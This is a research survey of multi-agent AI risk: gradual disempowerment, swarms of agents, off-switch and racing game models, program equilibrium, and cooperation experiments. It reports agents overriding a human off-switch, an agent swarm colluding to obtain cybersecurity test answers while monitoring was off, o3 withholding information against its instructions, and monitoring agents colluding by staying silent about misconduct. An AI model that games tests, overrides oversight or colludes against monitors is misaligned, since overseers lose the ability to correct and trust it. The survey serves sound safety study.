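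The losses would also reinforce one another. Automated companies could spend their profits on lobbying. A government funded by taxes on those companies would have less to fear from voters, and AI-generated media could persuade people that the change was natural or desirable. People who tried to protect their economic position would already have lost some of the political influence they needed. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that prevention would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation, and much more research and data.

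*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic part of this process, in which AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, and people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford basic necessities. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional and multi-agent because no single agent or event causes it. Much of the remedy would therefore lie outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and meeting people's needs.

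Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If its institutions are already strong, a government can keep answering to its citizens for at least decades after it stops needing their taxes. Full automation would be a harder test, since Norway still needs its citizens to work, police the streets and defend the country.

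*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. AI development depends on investors, customers, electricity and public order. Mass unemployment could shrink the market for AI products or bring to power a government that restricts them, so people's loss of power might stall while they could still reverse it. But if automated firms mostly sold to one another, as in the Production Web, people's lack of money would not slow them much.

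Other critics suggest giving everyone a loyal AI representative that explains what is happening and bargains for them. This resembles Christiano's reply to Critch, and it would help people who failed to notice their loss of influence or could not organise against it. It would help less if people no longer had jobs or effective votes to bargain with, because the other side could refuse even a well-argued request.

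People might instead keep their influence as owners. If they held shares in automated companies, or governments taxed the companies and distributed the money, people would remain customers without working. Their income would then depend on courts and officials continuing to enforce their claims. The order of events matters because voters can secure such claims more easily while the state still depends on them.

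### Groups less safe than their members

A group of agents can also be dangerous because of how its members affect one another. Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that combining safe agents often doesn't produce a safe system. For example, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had run an espionage campaign with a team of Claude agents whose individual tasks looked harmless. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show theoretically that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

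Anderson draws attention to agents that behave well in most situations but become misaligned in a particular one, whereas many older warnings concern an AI system that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. If one copy becomes misaligned, others in the same situation are likely to as well. Misaligned ideas might spread between agents, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, might affect all the agents that encounter it.

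If a company's AI agents are copies that always act alike, they could all misbehave at once, with none left to report the others. The average number of misbehaving copies doesn't reflect this danger. If each of 1,000 copies has a one in 1,000 chance of misbehaving in some situation, one will misbehave on average, whether the copies fail independently or always act alike.

The Gradient Institute warns that when identical agents share a weakness, they can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and a person overseeing them may mistake their agreement for confirmation. Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families. It also follows that showing a model has no stable hidden goal is not enough to establish that a large deployment of it is safe.

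Some evidence suggests that errors will be less correlated across copies of a model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated the errors of leading reasoning models into systematic and random parts, and found that a larger share of the errors was random on harder tasks. Random errors differ from copy to copy, so they are less likely to push a whole group in one direction. They could still spread if agents copied one another. Anderson notes that Papadopoulos and colleagues found such spread easy to mitigate for now, though that may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistically.

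Anderson's bolder claim is that "rogue" swarms, which act outside their principals' control, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The three-part argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms could lead indirectly to an AI takeover. Anderson compares its parts with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The first is formation. An ambitious goal takes more computing power, skill and access than one agent has, so an agent with such a goal has more reason to recruit others. Suppose 1% of agents have an ambitious goal, and half of them seek help, while only 1% of the other agents do. About a third of the agents seeking help would then have an ambitious goal. This account fits the Hugging Face incident, in which agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck.

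A swarm's goals could then drift. Agents may occasionally acquire new goals, and those with ambitious goals have more reason to persuade the others to share them. A goal that spreads easily would need to arise only once. Anderson calls this part of the argument more speculative. The incident does not support it, because the swarm kept to the modest aim of obtaining the answers to its cybersecurity tests.

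Selection acts on whole swarms of agents, because when people or accidents break some of them up, the most persistent and best hidden survive. OpenAI once disrupted its agents' coordination without noticing it, and the agents later re-established it. Anderson infers that surviving swarms will be more persistent "and thus more ambitious", but persistence does not imply ambition, since OpenAI's agents were persistent in pursuing a small goal.

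Anderson admits that the incident gives mixed evidence, but expects the three mechanisms to strengthen as agents become more capable. The circumstances were also unusual, since OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the tests and used models with weakened refusals. The agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat, which would make the group's influence on them look stronger than it was. Drexler's conditions for collusion are another reason for doubt, because a more ambitious plan usually needs more participants and more communication, and gives people more chances to discover it. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Platformer, is more alarmed. She thinks another jump of this size in agents' cooperation and ambition could lead them to try to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company.

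OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead agent helped teach them to defer to other agents. Developers could train them to resist other agents' influence, but Anderson warns that agents that hold firmly to their goals in this way may also become less willing to let people correct them.

### If every agent obeyed

Gradual disempowerment would still be possible if every agent faithfully carried out its principal's instructions, because it results from what people and institutions choose to automate. The Production Web would also still be possible if boards ordered their agents to stop consulting them. Christiano's reply requires agents that do more than obey. They must care what their owners want in the long run and warn them without being asked, and the owners must be able to act on the warning together.

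If agents were perfectly obedient, Hendrycks's argument would hold in part. They would not deceive their own principals or resist shutdown, but companies that gave their agents laxer instructions could still drive out more scrupulous rivals. Anderson's arguments about correlated misalignment and ambitious swarms both require agents that become misaligned, at least in some situations. The espionage campaign did not require misaligned agents, since agents that each follow their instructions can do serious harm together.

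More obedient agents would therefore remove much of the danger that Anderson describes. But they could also speed up the Production Web and gradual disempowerment, because people are more willing to delegate to agents that do what they're asked.

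## Formal models of shutdown, racing and agreement among several agents

Much of this debate is about incentives. Would agents that each accept shutdown still accept it as a group? Would rival developers neglect safety even if all of them feared the result? Could AI systems make binding agreements with one another? Game theorists have built mathematical models of these situations, which show exactly what must be true for the feared outcome to follow.

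### One agent with an off-switch

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal after someone has switched it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would prefer to leave the decision to a person. In their game, an agent is considering an action that is worth u to a human. The agent wants what is best for the human but is unsure what u is. It has three options:

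- act without asking, which yields u;
- wait, which lets the human either approve the action or switch the agent off;
- switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the agent thinks the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting is then worth 7 on average. If the human knows the true value and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 9, because the human stops the action in the bad case. With such a human, waiting is better than the alternatives when the agent is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly, and only as good as the best alternative when the agent is certain.

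Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch. They assume that the human approves an action worth u with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. If β is close to 0, the human almost always chooses correctly, and if it is very large, the human might as well toss a coin. Mistakes are most common when little is at stake. With β = 1, the human wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, but an action worth 3 only about 5% of the time.

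Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when the agent waits if its belief about u follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It does so if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

To see why, suppose μ is positive, so the agent's best alternative to waiting is acting. Waiting helps if the human blocks a harmful action and hurts if the human blocks a good one. Compare an action worth x with one worth −x. The human is e^(x/β) times as likely to block the harmful one, but the agent thinks the good value is e^(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the harmful one. Waiting is at least as good as acting if the human's ability to tell the two apart at least matches the agent's confidence, that is, if 1/β is at least 2μ/σ², which rearranges to the limit above. If μ is negative, the same reasoning applies to the choice between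 waiting and switching off.

When σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. If the agent learns more and its σ falls to 0.5, the limit drops to 0.125. So an agent becomes less willing to ask as it grows more confident about what people want. That is reasonable if it has learned correctly, but the formula depends only on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that is confident and wrong overrides the human just as readily.

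*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and calls the bell curve and error formula used here typically unrealistic. More fundamentally, the game assumes that the agent's only aim is to do what is good for the human. An agent with a different aim would not value the human's judgement and would treat the off-switch as an obstacle. The game therefore shows how an agent with good intentions can stay corrigible, but not how to give it those intentions.

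### Two agents with one overseer

Adding a second agent complicates the result even if both agents mean well. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied pairs of agents that could act or ask for supervision. When the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases one became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less reliable, whereas a single agent becomes less willing.

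In Agrawal and colleagues' version, each of two agents can take its own action, wait or switch off. Both want what is best for the same human, though they may disagree about what that is. The result is worth u1 if only agent 1's action goes ahead, u2 if only agent 2's does, and some combination of u1 and u2 if both do. If both agents wait, the human chooses whether to allow both actions, only one or neither. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is off. The pair is corrigible if both waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, neither agent would do worse by waiting instead.

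Corrigibility carries over to the pair if the values add, so that both actions together are worth u1 + u2. Agent 2's choice then adds the same expected amount to each of agent 1's options, so it does not affect which is best. This holds even if the human makes mistakes. Because e^((u1 + u2)/β) equals e^(u1/β) times e^(u2/β), the human in effect decides on each action separately, and the chance of approving one does not depend on how good the other is. Each agent therefore faces the same choice it would face alone, and the same is true for any number of agents.

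The values of agents' actions often cannot simply be added, for instance when the agents share a budget. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a firm with two possible advertising campaigns, one run by each agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so together they are worth 0.4u1 + 0.6u2. Each agent's beliefs about value have a mean of 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other's. All standard deviations and β are 1.

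The table shows what each agent expects from every combination of choices. Agent 1's expectation comes first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. Agent 2 would also wait if agent 1 were off. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expectation from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without permission. Once it has, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it launches too. Neither can then gain by changing its own choice, and no other combination of definite choices in the table is stable.

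Each agent launches its campaign because it distrusts the other's. If it waited, the manager might cancel the agent's campaign and leave only the other one running. Launching ensures that at least part of the budget goes to the campaign the agent believes in.

A rule that Agrawal and colleagues call the marginal contribution principle gives the same answer without the full table. To find out whether an agent will wait when the other acts, take the value of both actions minus the value of the other's action alone, and apply the single-agent limit to the difference. For agent 1 the difference is

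0.4u1 + 0.6u2 − u2 = 0.4u1 − 0.4u2.

Its mean is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. Its variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. The mean is above the limit, so agent 1 acts. For agent 2, the mean is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36, so it also acts.

The rule also shows how much the example depends on the agents' disagreement. If both expected each campaign to be worth 0, with the same uncertainty, the means would be 0 and both agents would wait. Yet the model assumes that each agent knows the other's opinion, and it is odd that two agents with the same aim wouldn't reconsider when they learn that they disagree.

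Two agents could also end up overriding the human even if their opinions are identical. Suppose their actions reinforce each other, so that together they are worth u1 + u2 + 0.15. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 would wait if the other agent were off, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55 on average, which is above the limit, so it acts too.

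Agrawal and colleagues conclude that agents reliably keep their corrigibility only in the special case where values add up, and that the failure is "not knife-edge, but the norm". This is too strong if it means that any small interaction between agents is dangerous. The agents most at risk are those that barely defer even when alone. An agent that expects 0.2 from its action would still wait with a bonus of up to 0.3. In the advertising example, it is no longer an equilibrium for both agents to act once their expectations shrink from ±0.48 to below ±0.3.

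The model leaves out much of what real agents do. Its agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, answer to one human and never revise their beliefs. If one agent moved first, it could show that it was willing to wait. Communication could also help, since in the advertising example both agents expect higher payoffs if both wait (0.39 and 0.40) than if both act (−0.10 and 0.10). But agents could also mislead each other, and Agrawal and colleagues expect greater difficulties when there are several principals.

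### Racing to build the first powerful AI

Developers also face situations where each would be better off if all held back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and M and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. The larger M is, the more capability matters relative to low safety in deciding who wins.

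A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e stands for enmity. The teams do not care who wins if e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting safety by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/M. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winning AI succeeds with probability s and success is worth e more to the winner. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when se/M = 1/n, so teams choose

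s = M / (e × n),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. Doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the safety level, unless the teams were already choosing full safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risk, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

When everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected utility is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it stays behind. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking unless the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, which can be very low in a close race. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.1, the leader takes a 90% risk of disaster.

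The following table gives the overall chance of disaster at full enmity, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What teams know | M = 2, two teams | M = 2, five teams | M = 10, two teams | M = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and skill matters enough, every team chooses full safety however many there are. If teams know only their own capability and M is large, adding teams can lower the risk, from 1.3% to 0.5% in the table. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance that every team falls in the bottom half of the capability range is 1 in 4 with two teams and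 1 in 32 with five.

In the model, a team without rivals would always choose full safety, since it would gain nothing from less. This seems to favour a unipolar world, but the model counts every AI that works as a success, whatever its owner does with it, and so leaves out the dangers of concentrated power that lead Naam and others to prefer several powers. When capabilities are public, close races are the most dangerous, which conflicts with the idea of keeping rivals close behind the leader so that none can dominate.

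### Later models of the race

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they know least about one another. That finding has not held up well in other models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, so that the state with the better combination of capability and speed does not always win. With two states, the chance that one wins is

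1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 10. Public knowledge of capabilities can still frighten close rivals into cutting safety, but it also lets states that are far apart relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger except when the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which the smallest lead guarantees victory.

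Secrecy looks even worse when developers can react to one another over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to stop cooperating.

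Fudenberg and Koh also find that greater danger can make firms more careful. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, and at high levels only keeping pace is stable. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety knowledge both do better by keeping pace if the yearly risk from racing exceeds the profit growth they would give up. That lost growth is (1 − g) times the rate at which racing together would raise their profits, where g is the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of the firms' top speed. For example, if racing would raise profits by 10% a year and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, keeping pace is better for both when the risk is above 5% a year. Firms that underestimate the risk would still race.

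Newer models mostly agree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

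*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much more slowly competing AI labs would choose to go if they could agree on a speed. In the paper's main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs jointly chose one research speed for all, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to go that fast.

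A lab that slows down alone achieves much less in this model, because its rivals slow only part of the way. An agreement that covers safety checks but not speed would not slow the race. Gan considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, such an agreement. If every lab published its research findings immediately, however, labs would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with the finding that public information makes close races more dangerous, because a lab that knows a rival is close behind can still hope to beat it, whereas a lab that shares all its findings cannot. In practice, labs would publish with delays and keep some work private.

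*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. This fits the prediction that weaker teams take more risk, though the players did not face a real disaster.

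### Agreements between programs that can read each other

In the races above, nobody can make a promise that others are certain to believe. Computer programs may be able to, because one program can read another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose both players submit this one:

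*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

With the payoffs used earlier for the two developers, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. These programs cooperate in a single round, whereas tit-for-tat needs repeated rounds to sustain cooperation.

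Mutual cooperation is only one of many possible results. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind, which can read each other, can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. The programs could therefore reach an unfair agreement in which B always cooperates while A defects half the time, which gives A an average of 4 and B 1.5. B still does better than it would by refusing, which would bring it at most 1. The programs could also both defect, as in the ordinary game.

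Requiring an exact match is a practical weakness, because two programs that differ by a single space would defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives this as a reason to look for more robust programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. This program can cooperate with opponents that aren't identical to it, and it never cooperates with one that defects.

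When two such programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate nevertheless, thanks to a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

1. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so C is true.
3. The programs' own system of logic can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" can also prove C.
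5. So C has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

This still works if the programs can search only for proofs below a length limit, provided the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises this branch of game theory in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

A program can also run its opponent to see what it does. If both did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. Oesterheld's program avoids the problem by cooperating with a small probability and otherwise simulating the opponent. If that probability is 5%, the chain stops after about 20 steps on average. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), this method suits opponents whose code is hard to interpret, but it works less well with more than two players. With three, each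 simulation starts almost two new ones, so their number grows exponentially.

### Peace between agents or collusion against people

Programs that can check each other's code could help rival developers stop racing, and could also restore deference to the manager in the advertising example. Suppose each agent lets a program decide for it, and the program waits if the other agent's program is identical and acts otherwise. Agent 1 expects 0.39 if it keeps this program and at most −0.10 if it switches to another. Agent 2 expects 0.40 if it keeps the program and at most 0.10 if it switches. Neither gains by switching, so both wait for the manager.

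The same device would also help agents that want to deceive their principal. If one agent monitors another, "cooperate" can mean staying silent about misconduct and "defect" can mean reporting it. Duclaux and colleagues study program equilibrium for this reason.

Program equilibrium also shows that the agreements Yudkowsky fears, in which AIs bargain without people, are logically possible. Whether today's AI agents could make them is less clear, for several reasons:

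- Agents seldom see each other's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a neural network behaves.
- Even if they did, the weights contain no readable rule from which to prove what an agent will do.
- Copies of one model have the same weights, but usually different instructions and memories, so a test for an exact match would fail.
- An agent must be sure that the program it has read is the one that will actually run.

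Agents might be able to cooperate with less information about each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explores cooperation between players that know only how similar they are. Duclaux and colleagues let programs hold incomplete beliefs about their opponents, like those an agent might form by questioning another agent or learning that the same company made both. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. More cooperation also emerged when successful programs spread at the expense of others. These were simple programs, not language models, but the result suggests that developers should limit what a monitoring agent knows about the agent it watches.

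Neural networks are hard to read, so agents could also hand a decision to a short program that both can read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games where the players submit such programs. People can inspect these programs more easily too, so they suit open agreements between rivals better than secret agreements against an overseer.

### What the proofs establish

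A computer has checked the proofs in much of Duclaux and colleagues' work, so there is little reason to doubt them, but the checks do not cover whether real agents meet the proofs' assumptions.

Models are most powerful when used to refute general claims, because one counterexample is enough. The advertising example shows that a group of corrigible agents need not itself be corrigible, and Tennenholtz's program shows that rational players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. We can't infer from either result how often real agents will be in such situations.

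Predictions about size or frequency require measured parameters. Nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies or the β of a typical overseer, so the disaster percentages are illustrations. The direction of an effect is sometimes more dependable than its size. In most of the racing models here, more competitors mean more risk, even though the models start from different assumptions. Their results differ on whether openness helps, because that depends on how much luck matters and whether developers can respond to each other.

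All the equilibrium models also assume that each player chooses what is best for itself given what the others do. Language models learn much of their behaviour from human writing and later training, and may cooperate or defect for reasons unrelated to payoffs.

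## Laboratory experiments on cooperation and conflict between AI agents

Researchers study how language models behave by putting several agents in a game or shared task where they can help or harm one another, then varying the model, rules or instructions.

### Fishing and giving games from 2024

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two variants replace the lake with a pasture or a river. The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, and many models never managed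 it. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When the experimenters added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33%.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether generosity would spread. In their game, one agent gives some of its resources to another, which receives twice the amount. No two agents meet again, but a donor can see how the recipient treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the 12 agents survive, and new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer on average, groups of GPT-4o agents gave less and less, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Cooperation failed to build up in two of the five Claude runs. Both began with slightly smaller gifts (44% and 47% of the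 donor's resources, against 50% to 54% in the others), so small initial differences may have lasting effects.

The experiment does not clearly test Hendrycks's claim that selection favours selfishness, because selection may not have caused the results. Claude agents may become more generous each time they rewrite their predecessors' advice, regardless of which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a comparison group without selection.

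### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Experiments in 2025 suggested that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperate less than ordinary ones. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the agents sharing it. If all seven share one pool, a token is worth 1.6 to the group but returns only about 0.23 (1.6/7) to its contributor. Agents could also choose a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The instructions did not suggest any goal.

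| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

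People in the experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, but o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, which suggests that something else in the models' training may explain part of the gap. The high-effort figure comes from a single run. Larger contributions did not always make a group richer. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, probably because each punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

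*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in six economic games. Reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to enforce norms, and groups with more of them earned less over repeated rounds.

More recent models seem to defect whether or not they are reasoning models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four one-shot games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Five of the models, including two that were not reasoning models, defected almost every time. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated in about half of its decisions in most of the games. However, Tewolde and colleagues had told every agent to maximise its own points. An agent that defects under that instruction is doing what its principal asked, so a low cooperation rate is not in itself a sign of poor control.

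Other models cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% of the time when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions. Its cooperation doesn't look like a calculated strategy, since it didn't vary with the difference that most affected the human players.

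Results can also depend on details that seem minor. According to *The Memory Curse* (2026), longer records of past play tend to reduce cooperation, and models that answer without written reasoning behave erratically. In one game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no record of earlier rounds, 0.2% with a record of one round, 99% with three rounds and 0% with five.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate when they have no conflict of interest. Each of ten copies of a model had tasks that required information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, o3-mini 50% and the more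 capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, general capability was almost unrelated to performance in this experiment.

To test whether models were unwilling or unable to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to do the rest of the job. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. o3 mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39% of its private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in none. The method is imperfect, since o3-mini did much worse when a program made the requests (17%) than when it made its own. But o3's output nearly tripled when it received a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information it sent, which suggests that it had been holding back.

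This result is more worrying for control than defection in a prisoner's dilemma, because the agents failed to follow clear instructions. It also shows that stronger models sometimes, but not always, cooperate less than weaker ones.

### Contracts, votes and knowing the other is similar

Tewolde and colleagues also compared ways of encouraging cooperation, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models scored 7% without any of these mechanisms, between 23% and 32% when agents were shown their partners' past behaviour, 59% when the same agents played repeatedly, 70% with a mediator that could act on the agents' behalf, and 80% with binding contracts.

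They then simulated what would happen if users switched to the models that earned most. The payoff rose to 99% or more with repeated play, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% without any of these. Whether selection between models rewards selfishness therefore depends on which behaviour the rules make profitable, though a quick reading of Hendrycks might suggest that it always does. The contract result supports Salib and Goldstein's hope that AI systems would keep to profitable bargains, but the experiment guaranteed enforcement, which a court might not be able to do.

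Agents do less well when they must write the rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery propose laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that got through 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed all five, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents often drafted laws that would have reduced the group's needs by removing a member, but voted them down.

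Agents may also cooperate because they believe they think alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, usually switching between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and returned to defecting at higher scores.

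The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own gain. Many treated the score, s, as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed the other player would defect otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier for the two developers, cooperating is then worth 3s and defecting 1, so cooperating is better whenever s is above one third, though this threshold depends on the payoffs.

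This weakens one of Drexler's safeguards, which is to limit communication. That makes collusion harder, but copies of a model might collude without communicating if each knows that the others are copies. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players, so collusion may also be harder in large groups of reviewers. But Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so an agent might be able to win another's cooperation by falsely claiming to resemble it.

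### Agent teams on shared software

Most of these games reduce cooperation to one simple choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments closer to real work. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. All had the same instructions and shared a forum, but each had its own virtual machine. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

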